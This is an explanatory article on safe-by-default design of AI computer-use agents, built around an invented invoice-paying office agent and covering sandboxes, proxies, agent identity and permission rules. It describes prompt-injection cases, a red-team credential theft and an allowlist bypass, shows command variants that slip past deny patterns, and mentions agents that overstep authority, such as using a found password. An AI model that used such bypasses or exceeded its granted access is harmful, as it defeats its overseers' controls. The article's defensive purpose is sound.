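# Safe-by-default design of AI computer-use systems

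## What computer-use systems are and what "safe by default" means

A computer-use system is an AI model together with the software that lets it act on a computer through the screen, commands or tools. The system itself clicks, types, runs commands, and changes files and accounts, whereas a chatbot returns text that a person can act on or ignore. An "agent" is the model acting within such a system, step by step, towards a goal a person has set.

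Such a system is safe by default if, with its default settings, it takes no unauthorised action, even one that nobody foresaw. Loosening the controls should take a deliberate step. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, works roughly this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent asks the user before it runs commands or modifies files, and that a user who wants no questions at all has to start it with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option.

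"Safe by default" is a narrower idea than "safe". A system that makes a foolish payment can still be safe by default if a person authorised the payment.

### An office agent and its invoices

In the running example, which is invented, a bookkeeper at a small company types, "File this month's supplier invoices and pay the ones that are due." The agent works in four places, and the company lets it use the bookkeeper's own logins because that is easy.

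| Where the agent works | What the task needs | What the bookkeeper's login also allows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared accounts folder | Reading supplier records, saving new invoices | Deleting past records, opening the payroll files |
| Accounts mailbox | Reading invoices that arrive as attachments | Sending mail in the company's name |
| Supplier portal, a website where suppliers post invoices | Downloading invoices | Changing a supplier's contact and bank details |
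| Company bank account | Paying known suppliers what the company owes them | Paying anyone, up to the balance |

Anyone in the world can write to the mailbox, and a bank transfer is hard to take back.

### One turn of the loop

The model has no direct connection to the computer. It takes in text and images and produces text, some of which takes the form of a request for an action. The harness, which is the software around the model, passes it observations, carries out its actions and can refuse them. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who build on the Claude models, lists 17 kinds of request, among them a screenshot, a left click at given pixel coordinates and the typing of a string. One turn, with the invoice agent on the bank's payment page, goes like this:

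1. The harness sends the model the task, the history so far and the latest screenshot.
2. The model returns a request, for example to click at a point where the screenshot shows a "Pay" button.
3. The harness carries out the request or refuses it.
4. The harness sends back the result, which may be a new screenshot, an error or a notice of refusal, and the next turn begins.

The loop ends when the model returns no further request or the harness reaches its turn limit. OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Computer use*, describes the same loop in different terms.

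Both companies' models can return several actions at once, so a single response might select the payee, type the amount and press "Confirm". For this reason, Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to put the check before each action in the batch. A harness that checks only once per response could request confirmation for the harmless first click and then make the payment without confirmation.

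### Who takes part, and where a refusal can happen

A computer-use system involves four parties. The model developer trains the model and offers it to others. The harness builder writes the software that runs the loop. The deploying organisation uses the system on its own accounts, data and machines, and the user gives it a task. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, Anthropic develops the Claude models and also builds Claude Code, and a firm that writes its own loop around OpenAI's service for its own staff is both harness builder and deploying organisation. Suppliers and strangers who write to the accounts mailbox have no authority over the agent, though it reads what they write.

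The system can refuse at several points between the bookkeeper's request and the bank transfer. First, the model can decline to propose the action. Developers train models to do this, but training only makes refusal more likely, and written instructions don't guarantee it either. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on its user's own machine, and three similar systems. These agents load instruction files at start-up, which usually include some security guidance. The guidance works only if the model follows it, so text that the model reads later can override it.

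The harness can block a model's requested action before anything runs. OpenAI's sample code passes each action through a checking function first. It also stops when OpenAI's service raises a safety check, unless the developer has added a human approval step. Elsewhere in its guidance, OpenAI leaves enforcing limits and applying permission rules to the developer's execution environment.

The operating system, which sits beneath the harness, can block access to a file or a network connection even if the harness has allowed it. A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces around the agent to block such access systematically. The service the agent is using can also refuse a request, as when a bank rejects a transaction that would exceed an account's daily limit. These checks can be ordinary code, which gives the same answer to the same request every time.

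Pirch and colleagues compare this arrangement to an operating system. The model is like an untrusted user, and the harness is like the kernel, the core program that every other program must go through to reach files and devices. In all four current agents they tested, the code that controls access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. This is a weakness because a problem in one can spread to the other, which an operating system prevents by keeping them apart.

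### Five principles from 1975

The rules behind safe-by-default design are older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) addressed computers shared by many users who should have different powers. Its opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, sets out eight principles, five of which bear most directly on computer use.

The first is fail-safe defaults, which means a system should start from no access and identify the conditions under which it grants some. For an agent, this is default-deny, where the harness refuses any action that is not explicitly permitted. An allowlist is a list of what is permitted, with everything else refused.

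Least privilege means that every program and every user has only the permissions the job requires. The invoice agent would be able to read the mailbox but not send from it, and would lose read access once the invoices were done. Saltzer and Schroeder justified the principle mainly by the damage it prevents when something goes wrong by accident, and the same reason applies to agents.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing an earlier approval, since the authority may have changed. For example, a bookkeeper's approval of a payment to a supplier on Monday is poor grounds for paying the same supplier at a new account number on Thursday.

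Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to open a lock. When different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a bank safe-deposit box. The same principle applies when an agent can prepare a payment but only a person can release it, as long as the agent cannot also use the person's login.

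Psychological acceptability means that the protections the other four principles call for must be easy enough to use that people routinely apply them correctly. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, point out that people tend to reject or disable burdensome security mechanisms. With agents, the burden is usually approval prompts, and a steady stream of them leads to approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading.

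### Default-deny against a list of forbidden actions

One alternative to default-deny is to let the agent do anything that isn't on a list of dangerous actions. Such a list is quick to write and rarely interferes with the agent's work, but it prevents a harm only if it covers every route to that harm.

A user's SSH keys, small files that allow logins to other machines, sit in a folder named `.ssh`. A rule can forbid Claude Code's built-in Read tool to open anything in that folder. But according to teaching slides from the University of Texas at Austin, the rule does not stop the agent from running `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, a command that prints the key on the screen. Guidance from the University of Vermont explains that the agent can reach the same files through its built-in tools or the command shell, and that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other.

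A vendor can close this hole, and may already have done so in a later version of the product. But Python and many other programs can also read files. The Texas slides class rules that match the text of a command as guardrails against accidents, which fairly describes the use of a forbidden list.

Saltzer and Schroeder made a more general argument about how each kind of rule fails. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, which somebody notices quickly, while a mistake in a list of exclusions allows something illegitimate, which may go unnoticed in normal use. If the company forgets to put a new supplier on the invoice agent's allowlist, the payment stalls and the supplier calls. If it forgets to forbid changes to bank details on the portal, it may not find out until money is missing.

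Default-deny leads to stalled payments and telephone calls, so products soften it. Anthropic explains that Claude Code, in its manual mode, starts with read-only permissions and asks before it edits a file or executes a command, except for a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `cat`, which it runs without asking. Reading without asking does little harm in a folder of source code, but it could do a good deal in the accounts folder, where the payroll files are.

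### Why computer use strains the principles

Least privilege works only if a system can distinguish the agent from the person it works for. Saltzer and Schroeder use "principal" for the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and which is therefore accountable for their use. An agent that uses its user's logins is not a separate principal. When it makes a payment with the bookkeeper's login, the bank records the payment as the bookkeeper's and applies the bookkeeper's limits. The agent therefore has every power in the right-hand column of the table above, though the task required none of them.

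The danger in borrowed authority is called the confused deputy, after a story told by the programmer Norm Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates other programs) on a commercial time-sharing service. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the billing information was lost.

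Hardy traced the loss to the compiler, which held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to keep them apart. He rejected the idea of having the compiler check for the forbidden file name, because other sensitive files sat in the same directory and new ones would follow. He proposed giving the compiler a "capability" for each file it should write to, a token that both identifies the file and grants the right to use it.

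A language model is an unusually easy deputy to confuse because it is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads to turn it from its user's task. The injection is indirect when the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something it later processes. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview. In an ordinary database, programmers can keep instructions and data strictly apart. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C concludes that models are "inherently confusable" and that the flaw may never have a complete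 fix. He asks designers to constrain what the system can do with safeguards that are not themselves language models. He is skeptical of filters for known phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, which is the same weakness the forbidden list has.

Loose language also makes it hard to set an agent's permissions in advance. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can request permissions to match, but an agent has no fixed purpose until somebody types a task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses the example request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", where GitLab is a site on which programmers track their work. Under least privilege, the agent could only open that issue and write in its comment box. No administrator could have written that rule beforehand, and the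 user did not spell it out either. If the next request is to summarise the issue, the right permissions change, and by then the agent may have read text from strangers that could distort any attempt to work out the new ones.

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. The instruction "pay the ones that are due" is also ambiguous, since it could mean due today or due this month, and it leaves open what to do with an invoice that the company disputes.

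Complete mediation is less effective if the harness sees actions at the wrong level. A click at a pair of coordinates can open a menu or transfer a month's revenue abroad, and the harness sees the same request in both cases. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it senseless to write policies about clicks and keystrokes, and look for a level at which an action's meaning is visible, such as the messages a browser sends to a website. Having another model interpret each click helps, but it makes the check probabilistic again. If a monitor correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can still search for the 1% it allows.

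### Four causes of harmful action

Anthropic sorts the reasons an agent might take a dangerous action into four. The invoice illustrations are invented.

- Overeager action: the agent understands the goal and, in good faith, goes beyond what the user authorised, as when it meets a payment limit and uses a director's password that it found in an old email.
- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges what an action will affect, as when it clears out a folder that it takes for a working copy and that is the only copy.
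- Prompt injection: planted text redirects the agent, as when a PDF invoice contains a hidden instruction to change the supplier's account number.
- Misaligned model: the model pursues a goal of its own, as when it copies the company's bank credentials for a purpose that no person gave it.

The defence in every case is to block the action, which a harness can do without knowing the cause. Recognising which actions to block is harder, especially when the agent is overeager, because its reasoning contains nothing hostile and the step looks like competent problem-solving. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misaligned models in practice, though it tested every release for misalignment. It wrote this around the time of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and has since released several models that are more capable at computer use.

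## Limiting what the agent can reach: files, network and accounts

Some limits hold regardless of the model's output because the operating system, a network relay or an outside service enforces them. For example, an agent can't leak payroll files if the operating system stops it from opening them.

In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a security researcher used an email to trick a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up work, but one step told the agent to read a file of credentials (passwords, keys and similar secrets used to prove identity) and send the contents to an outside address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the agent completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the agent's own user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack.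 Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment could have stopped it, with one boundary to keep the file out of reach and another to block the transfer.

### A boundary around files

An agent can usually write freely in one folder, its workspace, but nowhere else on the disk. The invoice agent's workspace would be the folder for this month's invoices. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, both enforce this limit with Seatbelt, a part of macOS, or bubblewrap, an open-source tool for Linux. The harness runs each command under these restrictions, which also apply to every program the command starts. If any of them tries to write outside the workspace, the operating system returns an error.

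Limits in the operating system close the gap left by a list of forbidden commands, because they apply to every process, however it began. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI red team (a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses), explains that a harness can inspect a command before it starts but can't monitor what the command does afterwards. Attackers often use an approved tool to reach a restricted one.

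Vendors restrict reading less than writing. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole computer, including, Anthropic warns, credential files. The sandbox has no built-in list of such files, so users have to name the ones to block or turn on a setting that blocks reading outside the working folders. Codex has a similar option, which OpenAI recommends for keeping secrets unreadable while still allowing writes to the workspace. NVIDIA recommends limits on reading but does not require them. These limits should have higher priority for an office agent, since leaking a payroll file does harm even if the file is not changed.

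### One guarded way out to the network

A network limit works best when the agent's commands have no direct connection at all and must go through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. Suppose that the invoice agent runs a command to download an invoice from the supplier portal:

1. The command asks the proxy to connect it to the portal's address.
2. The proxy looks for that address on its allowlist.
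3. If the address is on the list, the proxy opens the connection and passes the traffic along.
4. If it is not, the proxy refuses, or the harness asks a person.

Claude Code's sandbox works this way, and its allowlist starts empty. It prompts the user the first time a command needs a new site, though an administrator can have the proxy refuse instead. If the user approves, the agent can reach that site for the rest of the session. NVIDIA considers this inadequate and recommends a fresh approval for every connection that breaks the isolation rules. Saltzer and Schroeder had the same objection to reusing an old approval.

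Codex starts with the network off for the commands it runs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes separate switches for network access and the proxy. A user who turns on network access but forgets the proxy gives the agent unrestricted outbound access, so one careless change can remove the safe default. With both switches on, the proxy blocks every outside site until someone allows it, and rules that block a site override rules that allow it. The proxy also fails closed, meaning it blocks a connection when a check breaks or gets no answer, for example when it cannot look up an address in time. OpenAI's central policy for its own staff's use of Codex allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

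File limits and network limits do little on their own. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) points out that an agent with unrestricted network access can send out any file it can read, and an agent that can write to any file can tamper with the system to get past the network limit.

United States agencies now give similar advice. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include least privilege, single-use machines, and strict network allowlists behind a monitored gateway. The agencies tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They wrote mainly for those who train and evaluate agents, but organisations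 that deploy agents can apply the same practices.

### The controls NVIDIA calls mandatory

NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory, on the strength of its experience with prompt injection.

- Block network connections except to known-good sites. An open connection lets an attacker take data out or operate the machine from a distance.
- Block writing outside the workspace. A computer runs some files automatically and consults others to decide where to send data, so a change to one of them can do damage after the session ends and beyond the sandbox.
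- Block writing to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are. These files can contain commands that the harness runs by itself, often outside the sandbox, and instructions that the model reads at every start.

NVIDIA is strictest about configuration files. Only the user may change them, by hand, and no approval prompt should let the agent do it. A person may approve other exceptions case by case, except for access to sensitive locations that the organisation blocks for all agents. Configuration needs the stricter rule because an agent that can edit it can remove its own limits. For example, if the company keeps its list of approved payees in a file that the invoice agent can edit, the agent can add a payee to the list.

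### What Codex and Claude Code switch on

Both products can meet most of NVIDIA's list, but they start from different places.

| | Codex on the user's machine | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | On | Off; the user or an administrator turns it on |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | The workspace, including temporary folders | The working folder and a temporary folder |
| Network for sandboxed commands | Off | Through a proxy whose allowlist starts empty |
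| Configuration files in the workspace | Codex's own folders are read-only | The sandbox blocks changes, and no permission rule lifts the block |
| Windows without a Linux layer | Has its own Windows sandbox | Runs commands without a sandbox |

Claude Code relies on permission prompts for protection until someone turns on its sandbox. The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages run outside it and follow permission rules.

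Claude Code also fails open when a missing component stops the sandbox from starting, and runs commands without the sandbox. An administrator can set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to make it exit instead, and can turn off a feature that lets the agent retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. Both settings are sensible for an organisation that relies on the sandbox, but its administrators have to know about them.

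Sandboxing can make an agent more convenient as well as safer. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, because users don't need to approve commands whose worst effects stay inside the sandbox. The figure is the vendor's own and doesn't measure harm. It also comes from programming, where much of the work stays in one folder. The invoice agent would probably gain less, because its riskiest steps, such as paying a supplier, take effect on somebody else's servers.

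### A separate machine for the agent

A virtual machine gives stronger separation than a sandbox around single commands. It is a simulated computer with its own operating system, running inside a real one. Anthropic chose this design for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. The virtual machine can access only two folders on the user's computer, one the user picks and the product's own settings folder. A folder can be read-only, readable and writable, or readable and writable with deletion blocked. The last option would suit the invoice agent, which has to save new invoices and has no reason to delete old ones.

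Anthropic chose the stronger boundary because the user may be unable to judge whether a shell command is dangerous. A programmer often can, but a bookkeeper usually can't, and approval from someone who can't read the command gives little protection. Anthropic therefore advises organisations to match the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to oversee the agent. If the typical user lacks the expertise to approve an exception, administrators should set a boundary that is always on and has no exceptions.

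Running the agent inside a virtual machine has drawbacks. Anthropic at first ran the whole agent there, so a failure at start-up left the user with nothing that worked. It later moved the loop that calls the model outside but kept running code inside, which it considers a minor loss of security. Isolation also blocks the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can export Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

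Anthropic reports that standard virtual-machine and container software proved dependable across its products, while a proxy it had written itself failed. This is a reason to prefer widely used isolation software to custom work, though the evidence is one company's account of its own incidents. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, has complained that sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He praised Anthropic's account as an exception.

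OpenAI's *Sandbox security* likewise advises developers who build their own agents to run the work in virtual machines or similar isolation, use separate environments for users who must not share data, and allow outbound traffic only to approved addresses.

### An agent on the user's own desktop

These boundaries help less when the agent works through the screen, because a sandbox around shell commands doesn't restrict mouse clicks. Claude Code opens applications and controls the screen on the user's actual desktop, and the harness prompts the user for permission for each application.

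Apple is adding controls of this kind to its operating system. It had warned that Full Disk Access, a broad permission on the Mac, could give some developers' apps access to a user's correspondence, documents and browsing history without the user understanding what the permission covered, and that more autonomous AI agents would make the risk worse. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* describes the changes in the second beta (test version) of macOS 27.3, from November 2026. Apple has split one permission for controlling the device and reading its data into two, called "System & App Protection Override" and "Accessibility". On-screen guidance encourages users to limit an app to the folders or other apps it needs. Users can also require an app to ask every time, and a menu bar indicator shows when one app controls another through the override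 permission.

The bookkeeper could give the invoice agent control of the browser and the invoice folder but nothing else on the Mac. But the changes apply only to new requests, so an agent that already has broad access keeps it. Makers of backup and assistive software can apply to keep the old behaviour. Some testers dislike the indicator because they cannot dismiss it, even for apps they approved long ago. Apple will have to weigh that complaint against the indicator's purpose, since a warning that users can hide would not reveal an agent working while they are away.

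### An identity of the agent's own

File and network limits cannot block unauthorised bank transfers without also blocking authorised ones at the same bank. Separating the two depends on the account the agent uses, which in the running example is the bookkeeper's.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, criticises this arrangement because sharing a login breaks accountability. This is a serious problem in finance, where a company may have to prove later who ordered a transfer. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it. It also warns against running an agent under a person's local computer account, which lets the agent impersonate that person and use everything the account can reach.

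The kind of credential matters too. Developers often give an agent an API key, a fixed string that lets a program use an online service. The key usually gives access to much of the service, stays valid for a long time and works for anyone who has a copy. Copies end up in configuration files and logs. NIST instead recommends tokens, which are digital passes that expire soon, allow a narrow set of actions and work only at a particular service. A technique called proof of possession also ties a token to a secret key that its rightful holder keeps, so someone who steals only the token cannot use it.

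With a token, the invoice task might run as follows:

1. The bookkeeper signs in to the company's identity service herself, on a page the agent does not control, and approves the task.
2. The identity service issues a token for the mailbox. It names the agent as the actor and the bookkeeper as the person it acts for, permits reading, and expires in an hour.
3. The harness presents the token with each request to the mail server.
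4. The mail server checks who issued the token, when it expires and what it permits. It would refuse a request to send a message.
5. When the task ends, the company cancels the token. The bookkeeper's own login keeps working.

Much of the technology already exists. NIST points to OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another on a user's behalf, and to newer extensions for more detailed permissions. The standards are less mature for consumers. A shop or bank has little control over its customers' agents, and may be unable to tell an agent from a person if the customer has given the agent a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, is looking at credentials that would tie agents to their users, but NIST describes that work as early.

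### Rights as an overlap

Giving an agent its own identity does not determine what it may do for a particular person. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a commentary from October 2026, argues that an agent need not inherit all of its user's authority. In its example, a purchasing specialist can open several document stores, but the specialist's agent needs to read only one set of data to summarise it.

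It is just as important that a user should not gain the agent's authority by giving it a task. Both conditions hold if the agent may do only what the company permits both the agent and the user to do. If *A* is the set of actions permitted to the agent and *U* the set permitted to the user, the agent is limited to their overlap, *A* ∩ *U*. For a spending limit, the overlap is the lower of the two amounts. The table applies the rule to the bookkeeper and to an invented trainee who may read invoices but not pay them.

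| Action | Agent's grant | Bookkeeper's rights | Trainee's rights | Agent working for bookkeeper | Agent working for trainee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the accounts mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open the payroll files | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Change a supplier's bank details | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pay a known supplier | Up to £2,000 | Up to the balance | No | Up to £2,000 | No |

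Limiting the agent to permissions that are in both its own grant and the user's rights prevents two failures. If the agent used its full grant for everyone, the trainee could get a £2,000 payment made just by asking. Hardy's compiler failed in the same way when it overwrote a file that its user had no right to touch. If the agent instead took on all of the bookkeeper's rights, a planted instruction could get it to access the payroll files.

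The company can narrow the agent's rights further, to the set *T* of actions that the current task needs. The rights then become *A* ∩ *U* ∩ *T*, and a token that expires when the task ends can encode this limit. *T* is the hardest of the three sets to specify, because people describe tasks loosely. But the company can fix *A* and *U* in advance, and it still benefits a good deal from those two limits.

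To calculate the overlap between the agent's rights and the user's, a service must recognise both. A bank that recognises only human customers cannot do this, so the company must either open a restricted account for the agent or put its own checks in front of the bank. Whether an agent should have its own identity is still under discussion. Anthropic asks whether it should be a separate principal or an extension of its user, and suspects that the answer is a blend. The overlap rule is one such blend, since it uses both sets of rights and records the two names separately.

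### Credentials the agent cannot read

Even a token with narrow permissions is safer if the agent never has it. NVIDIA recommends systems that supply a secret when a request needs it, without sharing it with the agent. A proxy can do this.

Anthropic built such a proxy for the version of Claude Code that runs on its own servers. Programmers use a tool called git to send their changes to a shared site such as GitHub, which requires a credential. The agent's sandbox contains only a limited credential that the proxy accepts. When the agent sends a change, the proxy checks that credential and the content of the request, including whether the change is going to the branch the user configured. It then attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request. The token never enters the sandbox, so code running there cannot leak it.

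On a user's own machine, Claude Code offers a similar feature called masking. A command receives a placeholder instead of the secret, and the proxy substitutes the real value in requests to permitted sites. To do this, the proxy must be able to decrypt the traffic. If nobody has set that up, the site receives the placeholder and the login fails, which is inconvenient but doesn't expose the secret. Masking is optional, and users must configure it for each secret.

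Other designs keep secrets away from the agent. Claude Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the real computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a limited session token that can be cancelled without affecting the user's own login. The cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while it installs the software a task needs, then removes them before the agent starts work.

A proxy of this kind prevents theft of a credential but not its misuse. If the proxy attaches the bank's token to every request, the agent can still pay a fraudster without knowing the token. Checking the content of requests is therefore as important as hiding the token. The invoice agent's proxy should attach the token only to payments whose payee and account number match the company's records, and refuse the rest.

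### NIST's ten tenets

NIST has begun to turn its advice into a design standard for agent identity. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 responses, and NIST followed it in October 2026 with ten "Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems". Because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence", the project's name now has "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

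According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles call for each agent to have its own accountable identity, distinct from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, with people involved when the stakes are higher. The system should keep the agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to try, and should record its actions in a log that the agent cannot alter.

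NIST intends the tenets to work together. To stop a confused deputy, for example, it calls for delegated authority, least privilege, a policy separate from the agent, and access decisions that follow fixed rules. It admits that current standards and products do not fully meet every tenet. The project plans demonstrations with commercial products and a practice guide with example designs.

### Permitted sites and logged-in browsers

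An allowlist limits which sites an agent can send data to, but an attacker may have an account on a permitted site. Someone outside Anthropic reported that planted instructions in Claude Cowork led the agent to send files from the user's workspace to a stranger's account on a service that the allowlist had to permit. The proxy let the files through because it checked only the destination. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept requests to that service only if they carried the session's own token.

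Anthropic now treats each entry on an allowlist as permission to do everything the site allows. Large, general-purpose sites are therefore poor entries, since people can use them to upload files, publish and send messages. The supplier portal is safer than a public file-sharing site, but even the portal may have a message box. A company that needs a stronger guarantee has to check the account and the type of request as well as the address, as Anthropic's corrected proxy does.

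A logged-in browser is harder to contain. Once the bookkeeper has signed in to the bank, the browser keeps a session that identifies her on every page. An agent that controls the browser needs no password, and the bank treats its clicks as hers. The network allowlist has to permit the bank's site, and a per-app permission covers the whole browser, so neither can let the agent check the balance while blocking transfers. Limiting the agent's tokens doesn't protect the account if the agent can open the bookkeeper's browser and use her existing session.

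The company's best remedy is to keep the agent out of that browser and run it on a separate virtual desktop, with a fresh browser that signs in only to accounts made for the agent. At the bank, such an account could let the agent view balances and prepare payments to known suppliers, which the bookkeeper would then release from her own machine. If the bank or the portal offers no restricted account, the agent can still download invoices and draft a list of payments for the bookkeeper to enter herself.

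## Permission rules: how an action is allowed, put to a person or refused

A restricted bank account limits the harm the invoice agent can do, but an agent that may pay known suppliers up to £2,000 could still pay the same invoice twice. Permission rules deal with individual actions. Each rule allows a kind of action, refuses it or puts it to a person. The harness checks every action the model requests against these rules before anything runs.

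### The decision procedure

Claude Code checks its deny rules first, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, as Anthropic documents. With a last step for actions that no rule covers, the procedure is:

1. If a deny rule matches the action, refuse it.
2. Otherwise, if an ask rule matches, put the action to a person. If no person is present, refuse it.
3. Otherwise, if an allow rule matches, carry the action out.
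4. If no rule matches, refuse the action or treat it as in step 2.

The first matching rule decides, even if a later rule is more specific. In Claude Code, a deny rule for `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command to Amazon's cloud service, also blocks any single AWS command that an allow rule names. An administrator who wants an exception has to narrow the deny rule. This is inconvenient, but it means a careless allow rule can't undo a prohibition.

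Other products use a different order. Docker's agent software, for example, checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules. Suppose one rule allows payments to known suppliers and another requires approval for payments over £500. Under Claude Code's order, the harness would ask before paying a known supplier £1,450, while under Docker's it would pay without asking. A company should check the order before copying its rules from one product to another.

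Claude Code has a mode called `dontAsk` for jobs that run unattended. In this mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the harness refuses every action that would otherwise produce a permission prompt, including those that match an ask rule. Read-only shell commands still run, so a company would still need a deny rule to keep them from reading its payroll files.

Deny rules apply in every mode, even the one that skips permission prompts. An instruction typed into the conversation is weaker. If a user types "don't push" (don't upload the code), Claude Code's automated reviewer treats that as a reason to block uploads. But the reviewer rereads the conversation for the instruction at each check, and the harness may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a firm guarantee. A bookkeeper's typed instruction,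 such as "don't pay Harlow Paper until I've talked to them", could be dropped in the same way.

Harness builders can also add their own checks. In Anthropic's development kit, a developer's code can inspect each request before the rules take effect. The code can refuse an action, but if it approves one, the deny and ask rules still apply.

### Eight rules for the invoice agent

The policy below is an invented example. The harness looks up account numbers, due dates and past payments in the company's ledger, which the agent cannot edit. The harness refuses any action that no rule covers.

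| No. | Effect | Action | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deny | Open a file | The file is in the payroll folder |
| 2 | Deny | Delete or overwrite a file | None |
| 3 | Deny | Make a payment | The account number differs from the ledger, or the amount is over £2,000 |
| 4 | Deny | Change a supplier's details | None |
| 5 | Ask | Make a payment | The amount is over £500 |
| 6 | Allow | Read mail, open a file | The mail is in the accounts mailbox, or the file is in the supplier folder |
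| 7 | Allow | Save an invoice as a new file | The destination is this month's invoice folder |
| 8 | Allow | Make a payment | The ledger shows an unpaid invoice for that amount, now due |

Here is what happens to five actions.

| Requested action | First matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Save a new invoice in this month's folder | 7 | The harness saves it |
| Pay a known supplier £340, due today | 8 | The harness pays |
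| Pay a known supplier £1,450, due today | 5 | The bookkeeper decides; at night, the harness refuses |
| Pay £340 to a new account number given in an emailed PDF | 3 | The harness refuses |
| Replace a damaged invoice file with a good copy | 2 | The harness refuses, wrongly |

The harness can refuse the action without determining whether the PDF is fraudulent. If the supplier really has changed banks, the refusal means only that the company has to make a phone call.

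The refusal to replace the damaged file is a mistake, because the agent saved that file a few minutes earlier and nobody would miss it. A rule allowing overwriting in this month's folder would not help, since rule 2 comes first. The company should limit rule 2 to files that the agent did not create during the task. Similarly, Claude Code's automated reviewer by default lets the agent delete the exact jobs it started earlier in the session, but blocks it from deleting resources that it did not create and the user did not name.

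### How specific a rule can be

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that a system should decide whether to authorize each tool call when the agent makes it, instead of issuing a broad credential at the start. Between the user's request and the call, the agent may go through several planning steps and read documents from strangers and output from other agents. A valid credential shows which agent is calling, but not that the user delegated this particular action.

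A rule can apply at several levels, the broadest being the whole tool. If the harness gives the invoice agent no tool for sending mail, the agent cannot request that action. A rule on a single call can take account of circumstances, for example by limiting an approval to one payment.

A rule on arguments checks the values in the request, as rules 3 and 5 do. It works best when the values have a fixed meaning, like an amount or an account number. Patterns for shell commands have the same gaps as any list of forbidden actions. One of Docker's sample rules blocks commands that match `rm*-rf*`, such as `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, but misses the equivalent `rm -fr`.

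The harness can also limit the data that a tool returns. For example, to check an invoice, the agent only needs to know whether the account number on it matches the ledger. If the tool returns only "match" or "no match", the agent never sees the other suppliers' bank details.

Finally, a rule can cover delegation. Agents often hand part of a task to another agent, and they could easily bypass the rules this way if the second agent had wider permissions. Surapani and colleagues say that in a well-formed system authority shrinks with each delegation. In its automatic mode, Claude Code checks the description of a delegated task before the second agent starts, then applies the parent session's rules to each of that agent's actions. It ignores any permission mode set in the second agent's definition.

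### Clicks without names

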